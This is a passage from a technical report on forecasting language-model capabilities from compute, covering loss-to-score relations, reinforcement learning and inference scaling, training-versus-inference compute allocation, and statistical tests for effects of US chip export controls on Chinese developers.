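Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, checked the same idea with actual scores. They trained two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they apply normalisation, and plotted accuracy on several simple tasks against loss. The results for both versions followed the same trend. They conclude that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities, and that changing the data breaks this link. This also explains how the relationship between loss and capability can be stable while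 many task scores remain unpredictable.

### How often task scores are predictable

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

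"Predictable" here means that the score plots as a straight line against a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose score follows an S-curve therefore counts as a failure, although the two-step method is designed for S-curves. The 39% is a good reason not to assume that any given task will be predictable, but it probably understates what a forecaster with the right curve could predict. Krajewski and colleagues' better results came from 12 popular benchmarks and a consistent training recipe, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

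The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the 2025 study measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner. Details of the test matter too. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one research group's results but followed a clean trend in another's, and the two groups had used different numbers of answer options.

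Scores also fluctuate within a single training run. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores kept fluctuating in eight of nine task categories, and larger models were no steadier. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training, its multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If two models each vary that much independently, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a 4-point drop after a restriction could easily be noise. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints made scores steadier and slightly higher. Even without this, the average over all categories varied by only 0.6 points.

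### Equal loss, different results after fine-tuning

Developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training, so a forecaster also needs to know whether models with equal loss respond equally well to further training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that they may not. The team pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them in the same way on 12 tasks. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 140 tokens per parameter, seven times Chinchilla's ratio, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.6088. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

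By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the largest of these differences, 0.098, is about how much the loss of a model this size would rise if its developer cut training compute by more than half. Yet the model with the strongest weight decay performed better after fine-tuning, despite its higher loss. Kim and colleagues' experiments showed that developers who repeat scarce text have good reason to use strong weight decay, so a shortage of data could also change how loss relates to capability. Han and colleagues warn that for very large models trained for a long time, a lower loss may matter more than the advantage strong weight decay gives after fine-tuning.

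In an extreme case from chemistry, Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 prediction tasks. Loss kept falling with more training, but task performance peaked before the end of the first pass over the data. When they froze each model and trained only a simple final layer on top, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks. That model had fewer than 5 million parameters and saw nearly 9,000 tokens per parameter in each pass. Language models are far from this extreme, so the result is mainly a reason to check heavily over-trained models (those trained on much more text than their size calls for) separately.

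### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where small models score near chance on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. For example, if an answer has ten steps and counts only if every step is right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time scores 0.6%, one at 80% scores 11%, and one at 90% scores 35%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill then looks like a sudden jump in the score. But others, including Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, found abilities that appear only once loss falls below a threshold, and a better scoring method does not smooth out every jump.

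By late 2026, forecasters could predict some of these jumps from models that hardly score at all. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) made benchmarks gradually easier by showing the model part of a worked solution or blending its predictions with those of a stronger model. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, so the researchers could fit one curve to both compute and help and use it to predict the score without help. Using Delphi models of at most 10^20 FLOP, they forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model, 25.9%, to within 3 points. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The Delphi forecasts needed several training runs at most compute levels. With one run at each level, their average error rose from 3.3 points to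 10.2.

A restriction could cause the same jump in reverse. In the ten-step example, if a model's success rate per step falls from 90% to 80%, its score falls by more than two thirds.

### How a restriction can move the map

A cap on chips can change how capable a model is at a given loss, but only indirectly, by changing what developers train on and for how long.

A change in the data mix is the best-supported explanation for how the same loss could come to mean a different capability. Scarce compute gives developers a reason to filter text more strictly, and a copyright rule would remove some text. Suppose the developer in the first table also changes its data, and this moves the halfway point of the medium test up or down by 0.05. The loss forecast of 2.04 is correct in every row.

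| Effect of the new data | Halfway loss, m | Score after the cut | Fall from 71.7%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 53.3% | 18.4 |
| Helps on this test | 2.04 | 62.5% | 9.2 |
| Hurts on this test | 1.94 | 45.2% | 26.5 |

Over-training is a less certain route. A developer short of chips for serving users may train a smaller model for longer because it takes less compute to run, but a cap on training runs would discourage this. Before fine-tuning, the effect on how loss maps to capability is probably small. The 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues cites several findings that models with equal loss tend to do equally well, whatever their size and amount of training text. Krajewski and colleagues' formula also held at up to 160 tokens per parameter, with an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit. Han and colleagues' results give more reason for concern about the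 effect after fine-tuning.

Synthetic text changes the training data, so it could well change how loss relates to capability, but the direction is hard to guess. Text from a stronger model may be full of worked solutions, which would help on mathematics more than on tests of general knowledge. DeepSeek's distilled models, which kept far more of their teacher's score on one mathematics test than on another, suggest the effect will be uneven.

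The link between compute and capability can also shift without any restriction. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models and fitted an S-curve for each of six benchmarks, showing the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute stay below. It then tested each curve on models from the following period. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of 98%. On hard mathematics, the curve kept moving up, so models reached higher scores with the same compute. The test is lenient, since a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points on average, against 2.2 for the S-curve. The rise in mathematics is still large enough that a forecaster should allow for the earlier trend before attributing a later improvement to a restriction.

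### Checks to run

- Measure the loss of models from before and after the restriction on the same texts, and use several kinds of text. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed more than 200 sets of test text to predict scores accurately across different data mixes.
- Plot task scores against loss for both groups of models. If they lie on one curve, the old map still works for those tasks.
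- Find out where each test sits on its S-curve. Drop tests near the ceiling, and for tests near the floor use the probability of the right answer, or hints.
- Keep the prompts, the number of answer options and the scoring rule the same.
- Average over several checkpoints, and over several training runs if they exist, and compare any change with the usual fluctuation.
- Fine-tune both groups in the same way and compare them again.
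- Record the data mix, the tokens per parameter and the share of synthetic text, since a change in any of these is a reason to expect the map to move.

If the two groups lie on different curves, the forecaster can keep the loss forecast and refit only the second step, from loss to score. This takes little extra compute, because every checkpoint saved during a training run provides another pair of loss and score.

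## Adding post-training and inference compute

After pre-training, developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Users add to this when they let a model reason for longer, sample several answers or run agents in parallel. A restriction on training may leave much of this additional compute unrestricted, so a forecaster has to know how much it improves capability.

### How reinforcement learning turns compute into scores

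In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the results, for example by running code against tests. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as learning from it, but at the chip utilisation DeepSeek reported for V3, generation would still take nearly half the time.

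Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the score before it starts and A the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. (A and B have nothing to do with the coefficients in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.)

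Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, B is 1.5 and C_mid is 2,000 chip-hours. A cut from 100,000 to 10,000 chip-hours lowers the score by 2.4 points, from 59.9% to 57.5%. The next tenfold cut lowers it by almost 20 points. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how far along the curve a developer is.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chip-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Their longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

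### What moved the ceiling and what moved the speed

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger pre-trained model | Higher ceiling |
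| Generating attempts continuously while training goes on | Speed |
| How the method averages losses, scales rewards and selects problems | Mostly speed |

The loss function determines how scored attempts change the model's weights. Arithmetic precision matters because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the weight changes depend on the ratio of those probabilities.

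The division between ceiling and speed is less firm than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues got these results by changing one thing at a time in a basic recipe. When they started from their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Restoring the DAPO loss, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Higher precision raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the basic recipe, which is larger than the margin of error of about 0.02 estimated from three repeats of the same run. In the finished recipe, that gain nearly vanished.

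Larger batches and longer answers help only after a lot of training, so a developer with little compute has good reason to choose settings with a lower ceiling. A restriction could therefore lower the ceilings that forecasters observe without changing what the models could learn. Speed can change too, because the study measures compute in chip-hours. Continuous generation is faster mainly because it leaves fewer chips idle, so B partly reflects utilisation, which depends on the chips a developer can get.

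### Whether the curves hold further out

In its longest extrapolation, the 2025 study used a fit to 16,000 chip-hours of training on a larger mixture-of-experts model to predict scores up to 45,000 chip-hours. Later work has not gone much further. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* extended two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model to almost twice the compute used for fitting. The run trained only on mathematics kept rising in a straight line against log compute, while the run trained on both mathematics and code flattened as an S-curve would. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to held-out problems from the training collection, which is an easier test.

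*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied the same S-curve to a model that practises proving theorems on problems it helps to create. Dropping parts of the data moved the fitted ceiling by only 1.1%. This shows that the fit is stable, but not that the model would ever reach that ceiling.

Other 2026 studies ask how best to divide a fixed budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, split it into three factors:

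compute = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

In about 120,000 chip-hours of experiments on three base models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, at a point that depended on the base model and on the size and difficulty of the problem set. Making few attempts per problem produced faster gains at first but an earlier plateau. A developer whose compute is cut should therefore make fewer attempts per problem. If it keeps its old settings, it will lose more capability than necessary, and capability will appear to depend more steeply on compute than it does.

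*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most demanding test of such a rule. The researchers fitted their rule to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters at up to 8 units of compute, then used it to plan a run at 32 units on a 14-billion-parameter model. The rule's split beat one adapted from Chinchilla's by 4.0 points, equivalent to using about 1.4 times the compute. Its exponents changed by less than 0.04 when the researchers refitted the rule on software and web tasks. These results are encouraging, but they concern how to divide a budget, and the researchers checked the rule at only one point at large scale.

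### How pre-training limits the gains

A cap on pre-training can also reduce what reinforcement learning adds later. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, using 36 combinations of the two main stages. Their law is:

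score = f(pre-training loss) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference level. A lower pre-training loss raises the first term. The slope g, which is separate from method efficiency, grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. A developer that must pre-train on less text therefore starts lower and gains less from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

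Under this law, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A cut in total compute should then shift compute slightly back towards pre-training. Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to identify a ceiling. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics, but nearly all of the evidence for the shares comes from chess.

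### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

A trained model can use more compute on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by trying several times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds must be calculated for each question and then averaged. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 1% chance for each question in the other half. Its average is 25.5%, and putting that into the formula gives 95% for ten attempts. The true figure is 55%, because ten attempts raise the success rate on the hard questions to only about 10%. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a proof that software can check but difficult for a business plan.

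Gains from repeated sampling and from reinforcement learning do not simply add up. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, models usually did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Training had made them favour fewer strategies. But on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, one trained model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

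Models trained with less compute can make up for it by generating longer answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, compares how many tokens models need to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with 10^24 needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. This exchange rate comes from one score on one benchmark. Epoch AI says the tradeoff often works over a few orders of magnitude, after which adding more training or inference compute helps less and less.

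### Agents that work for longer or in parallel

An agent can spend millions of tokens on one task, testing and revising its work. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up software for chips. At each budget, they rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

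Independent attempts provide an exact baseline on this scale. If one group contains n attempts and another contains m, the best attempt overall is in the first group with probability n/(n + m). The odds are n to m, so the difference between the groups' ratings is 400 × log₁₀(n/m), and ten times as many attempts always gain 400 points. Several agents improved faster than this early on because they were building on their own work. With all the problems pooled, every agent was improving more slowly than this by the largest budgets, so starting afresh would have gained more than continuing.

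The best plan is therefore to stop each session at about the point where the rates cross and start another. On a packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. A 264-point lead means the better plan wins about 82% of comparisons. In programming contests where the agents had levelled off, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days, so better methods could still improve the agents' results substantially.

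### Dividing compute between training and use

For a model that serves Q queries with t generated tokens each, total compute is about

6 × N × D + 2 × N × t × Q

Training a smaller model on more text can reduce the second term, inference compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 2.7 trillion tokens reaches Chinchilla's predicted loss with the least training compute, 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A model half that size needs 6.6 trillion tokens and 21% more training compute to reach the same loss, but it uses half as much compute to serve each token. After serving about 3.4 trillion tokens, the smaller model has used less compute overall. A training cap of 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP would rule it out, even for a developer that would serve enough tokens to save compute with it.

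*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds repeated sampling to this calculation. Its formula has an extra penalty, G/k^γ, that shrinks with the number of attempts, k. A fixed inference budget that allows a 70-billion-parameter model one attempt allows a 7-billion-parameter model ten, so the best choice moves towards much smaller models trained for much longer. The team trained such models and confirmed that they did better, but all of them had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so the advice for large models is an extrapolation.

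The other way to trade the two terms is to change t. In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 289 billion parameters, and answers 26 billion queries with 1,000 tokens each. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is 3.2 times smaller. If MIRI's exchange rate holds for every query, the smaller model needs 14.4 times as many tokens, so each answer takes about 4.5 times as much compute. At this exchange rate, total compute is lowest when training takes about 40% of it, whatever the budget. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* likewise concludes that companies should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference if they can move it freely between them.

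| Situation | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Tokens per query | Tokens needed for the old quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training capped at 10^24, more chips available | 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Training capped at 10^24, same chips | 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5,100 | 14,400 |
| Chips cut tenfold, no cap | 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 320 | 14,400 |

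With enough chips, the capped developer can match its old quality, but it needs 2.8 times as much compute in total, nearly all of it for inference. With its old stock of chips, it can generate only about a third of the tokens it needs. A tenfold cut in chips doesn't change the best split of 40% and 60%, so both uses shrink tenfold. The developer then has to either give much weaker answers or keep its old quality for only about 2% of the queries.

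The table counts operations rather than chip time. At DeepSeek's utilisation for V3, inference in the first row would take nearly 80% of the chip time. A developer that wanted to save chip time would therefore train a larger model than the one in the table and have it write shorter answers.

### How companies divide compute now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI reports $4.1 billion for R&D compute and an implied $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60 to 40.

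These shares are not quite comparable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud partners use to serve its models, but OpenAI did not pay for this before 2026. OpenAI's figures therefore leave out some of the inference its models needed.

Final training runs used only about 5% of OpenAI's total compute in 2025 if they still took about a tenth of its research compute, as in 2024. The size of the largest run is also a poor guide to a company's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

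Figures for reinforcement learning alone are less reliable. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of the chip-hours for pre-training, far below Epoch AI's estimate of a fifth of the compute. Chips usually run less efficiently during reinforcement learning, so measuring chip-hours instead of compute can't explain the gap. The lower figure is easier to check because DeepSeek published the chip-hours for pre-training V3, the base model.

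Inference capacity is growing quickly everywhere. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (November 2026) later estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations alone would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity, because generating text often depends more on memory speed.

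### What a restriction moves

A cap on training runs pushes spending towards inference, and legal thresholds do not count the inference compute used to serve users. The cap directly limits only a small part of a large developer's compute, and the developer can use the rest to recover some of the lost capability on tasks where generating more tokens helps. This recovery would be expensive while demand for tokens is outgrowing supply. It would also reach users unevenly, since customers who pay for longer reasoning would get better results. Forecasters should therefore state the inference budget they assume for each predicted score.

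A chip shortage limits pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, but not always equally. An export control that restricts arithmetic speed but not memory speed, like the one that led to Nvidia's H20, slows pre-training most and inference least. Reinforcement learning falls in between because much of its chip time goes to generating attempts, which is inference.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of extra inference on governance depend on whether it mainly improves deployed models or goes into more complex training inside AI companies. Under a cap on final training runs, a company could make its next permitted run more efficient by using inference internally, for instance to write training text.

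Few of these curves can be treated as structural yet. The formulas for independent attempts hold under any policy because they are arithmetic, although a restriction changes the success rates that go into them. Several groups have fitted S-curves to reinforcement learning, so the shape is a reasonable starting assumption, but the ceiling and speed depend on the recipe and the base model. Four other results each rest on one group's published work: the joint law for pre-training and reinforcement learning, the allocation rule for training agents, the Elo curves for long sessions, and the law that adds repeated sampling to pre-training. The exchange rate between training compute and tokens has a little more support, since MIRI's comparison agrees with an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times more inference. A range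 that wide would change every row of the worked example except the first.

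## Testing for a break after chip export controls

US controls on advanced AI chips have restricted Chinese developers since October 2022, so forecasters now have several years of data to test for an effect. The controls may have changed how fast the training compute of Chinese models grows, how much capability Chinese developers get from a given amount of compute, or both. Forecasters need to separate these effects because older estimates of the link between compute and capability are still usable if only the growth of compute changed. If the link itself changed, those estimates are wrong even for a forecaster who knows exactly how much compute each developer has.

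### How break tests work

A structural break is a date after which the parameters of a fitted relation differ from those before it. When a forecaster has a particular date in mind, the usual method is the Chow test. It compares a single line fitted to all the data with two separate lines, one for the data before the date and one for the data after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain:

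F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines. There are n observations, and each line has k coefficients (2 for a level and a slope). If 40 models give S = 20 and S₁ + S₂ = 17, then F is 3.2, just short of the 3.3 needed for significance at the 5% level, even though splitting the data removed 15% of the squared error.

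If the date of the break is unknown, the forecaster can repeat the test at every possible date and keep the largest F. The largest of many values tends to be high even without a break, so the threshold for detecting one must be higher. For a line fitted to a large sample, the threshold rises from about 3 to about 5.9 when the search excludes break dates in the first and last 15% of the observations. These dates are excluded because too few observations lie on one side of them, which makes a recent break the hardest kind to find.

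Neither test separates a policy from anything else that happened around the same time. Training gets cheaper with or without export controls. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A comparison with unaffected developers removes changes that everyone shares. If affected developers' methods became four times as efficient after the controls and everyone else's became three times as efficient, the estimated effect of the controls is a 1.33-fold gain in efficiency. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the controls.

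The controls also have no single starting date. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 chips to mainland China, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). The ban widened to the H800 and A800 in October 2023 and to the H20 in April 2025. Testing each date and keeping the most significant result would be a mistake, because four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

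### Compute growth in China and elsewhere

Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute using a snapshot of its model database from 7 January 2025. It took the models that ranked among the ten largest in their group by training compute when they were released, and kept those that work with language, alone or with other kinds of data. This left 49 models developed in China and 60 elsewhere. Epoch AI then fitted lines to the logarithm of compute over time, allowing at most one break, with or without a jump.

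| Group | Preferred fit | Fit with the lowest BIC |
|---|---|---|
| China | Break in October 2021, then growth of 2.9-fold a year | Jump in April 2021, then growth of 3.5-fold a year |
| Elsewhere | No break, growth of 4.8-fold a year | Break in December 2019, then growth of 4.3-fold a year |

BIC is a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. When two fits had nearly the same BIC, Epoch AI chose the one that better predicted data left out of the fit, or the simpler one if they predicted about equally well.

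Both Chinese dates come before the controls, by 12 and 18 months. In the preferred fit, the compute gap between the two groups widens about 1.66-fold a year from October 2021 onwards, so it grows about 3.1-fold from October 2022 to January 2025. An analyst who compared only the start and end of that period could attribute the whole increase to the controls, although the gap was already widening at the same rate in the year before they began.

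The 2021 break is good evidence against the simple explanation that the October 2022 rule caused the slower growth, but much weaker evidence that the rule had no effect. The model allowed only one break, so it could not show a second one in 2022 or 2023. Epoch AI also rejected any fit in which compute suddenly dropped, because it considered such a drop implausible for the largest models. And Chinese compute might have grown faster after ChatGPT came out if developers had been free to buy any chip, in which case the rule would have held back growth without changing the slope.

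Until Washington tightened its export rules in October 2023, Chinese developers could still buy the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed. The snapshot ends 15 months later, and developers need some of that time to train and release a model, so a forecaster can't use these growth rates to judge the effect of the tighter rules.

### Capability at equal compute

For the second question, the most useful existing data come from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, in which Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this regression:

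Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Y is the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. It is calculated as Y = ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score adjusted for guessing. δ_t is the progress that all developers share in period t, ν_j is the lasting advantage of developer j, and ε is whatever is specific to one model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to 90%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. The effect for the last period, from July 2024, is 0.69 log-odds, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times more compute for the same score. These conversions are rough because β has a standard error of 0.19. At the two ends of its 95% interval, the same period effect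 would be equal to a 3.9-fold or 47-fold increase in compute.

Developers differ widely on this measure. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by about 2.5 log-odds. The nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between developers added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3.

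That percentage would change under a restriction on compute, since it is high partly because compute varied so much in the sample. If a cap held every large developer to the same amount of compute, differences in method would explain nearly all the remaining differences in score, even if β stayed at 0.79. A forecaster should use the slope from this study, with its margin of error, rather than the percentage.

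The slope also depends on which models the regression includes. For models from major developers, it is 1.10 in the half trained with less compute and 0.47 in the half trained with more. A restriction that pushed developers towards smaller models could therefore seem to steepen the link between compute and capability.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.64 in the first period and 0.16 higher in the last, but the difference was not significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.22 to +0.54, so the slope could have fallen by a third or risen by more than four fifths. This makes the result weak evidence that the slope stayed constant. The test also pooled all developers, whether or not the controls affected them.

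### Adding the controls to the regression

Testing for an effect of the controls takes two more variables. "Affected" is 1 for Chinese developers and 0 for others, and "After" is 1 for models released after the chosen date. It also helps to measure compute relative to a typical model, for example with x = log₁₀(C/10^24), so that the coefficients describe models of a realistic size. The regression becomes:

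Y = β₀ + βx + δ_t + ν_j + κ(After × x) + η(Affected × x) + τ(Affected × After) + φ(Affected × After × x) + ε

| Coefficient | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| κ | Change in the slope that all developers share |
| η | Difference in slope between Chinese and other developers before the controls |
| τ | Shift in Chinese developers' scores at 10^24 FLOP, beyond the shift elsewhere |
| φ | Change in Chinese developers' slope, beyond the change elsewhere |

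"Affected" and "After" don't need terms of their own because the developer and period effects already include them.

Suppose that β is 0.79, κ and η are zero, τ is +0.24 and φ is −0.16. At 10^24 FLOP, Chinese developers have gained 0.24 log-odds relative to others, as much as a doubling of compute would give. At 10^25 FLOP they have gained only 0.08, equivalent to about a 1.3-fold increase in compute, because their slope has fallen from 0.79 to 0.63. An estimate of τ alone would not show this difference.

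τ measures the change in Chinese developers' method efficiency, g, relative to other developers, and φ measures whether that change depends on scale. If both are zero, the controls may still have made Chinese models much less capable. Developers would have moved down an unchanged curve, and a forecaster could use the old slope to calculate how much capability they lost.

The sample starts in October 2022, so it has no earlier models with which to test the effect of that month's rule. The October 2023 revision is a better candidate, because the first of the study's three periods ends in September 2023 and the published data therefore already contain a year of earlier models. A sensible test would also start the "after" period somewhat later than the revision, since models released in late 2023 were trained on chips that developers already had.

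Comparing models at equal compute creates a problem of its own, because the controls affect compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A training run of a given size may therefore produce a Chinese company's flagship but only a secondary model at a large American company, and companies probably put more care into their flagships. Chinese developers could then look more efficient even if their methods are no better.

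### The closest published work

No published study appears to compare the capability of affected and unaffected developers at equal compute, before and after the controls. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference summary from April 2026, is the closest in subject. It reports that benchmark performance improved after successive rounds of restrictions on Nvidia chips, but scores were rising everywhere in those years. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares controlled and uncontrolled firms, but on their finances rather than AI capability.

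Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, use the right kind of design for this test but measure different outcomes. They counted how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied ("forked") language-model projects in the weeks around four US policy events. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. They also found more Chinese research on saving compute after the 2022 controls, including work on compressing models and running them on small devices.

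Both results are less reliable than the study's design suggests. Jin and colleagues inferred programmers' locations from the time of day, counting 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese. If the times are in UTC, GitHub's standard, those hours include the European working day and the American morning. For research, they compared the number of papers about efficiency rather than the share, so the Chinese figure would rise as Chinese AI research grew, even if interest in efficiency stayed the same. The number of papers also doesn't measure how efficient the models became.

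Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check on how efficiently Chinese developers use training compute, but not on whether that efficiency has changed. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If training compute outside China grows 4.8-fold a year and methods improve 2- to 6-fold a year, seven months of progress multiplies effective compute by 3.7 to 7.1. The actual gap in training compute was probably larger. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese trend would take about 2 years at 2.9-fold annual growth, or 1.5 years at 3.5-fold, to reach the level the trend elsewhere had already reached, which implies a gap of 6.5- to 8.4-fold.

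Dividing one range by the other suggests that Chinese developers got between 0.9 and 2.2 times as much from their compute as their rivals did. Distillation could explain the entire advantage, even at the upper figure. Without a similar estimate from before the controls, nobody can tell whether scarcity contributed to any advantage.

### How large a shift the data could reveal

Models vary so much in efficiency that even a well-designed test could miss an important change. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles of major developers' models, after allowing for compute, period and developer. That gap is 1.61 on a log₁₀ scale. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is about 0.63 if log efficiency is normally distributed.

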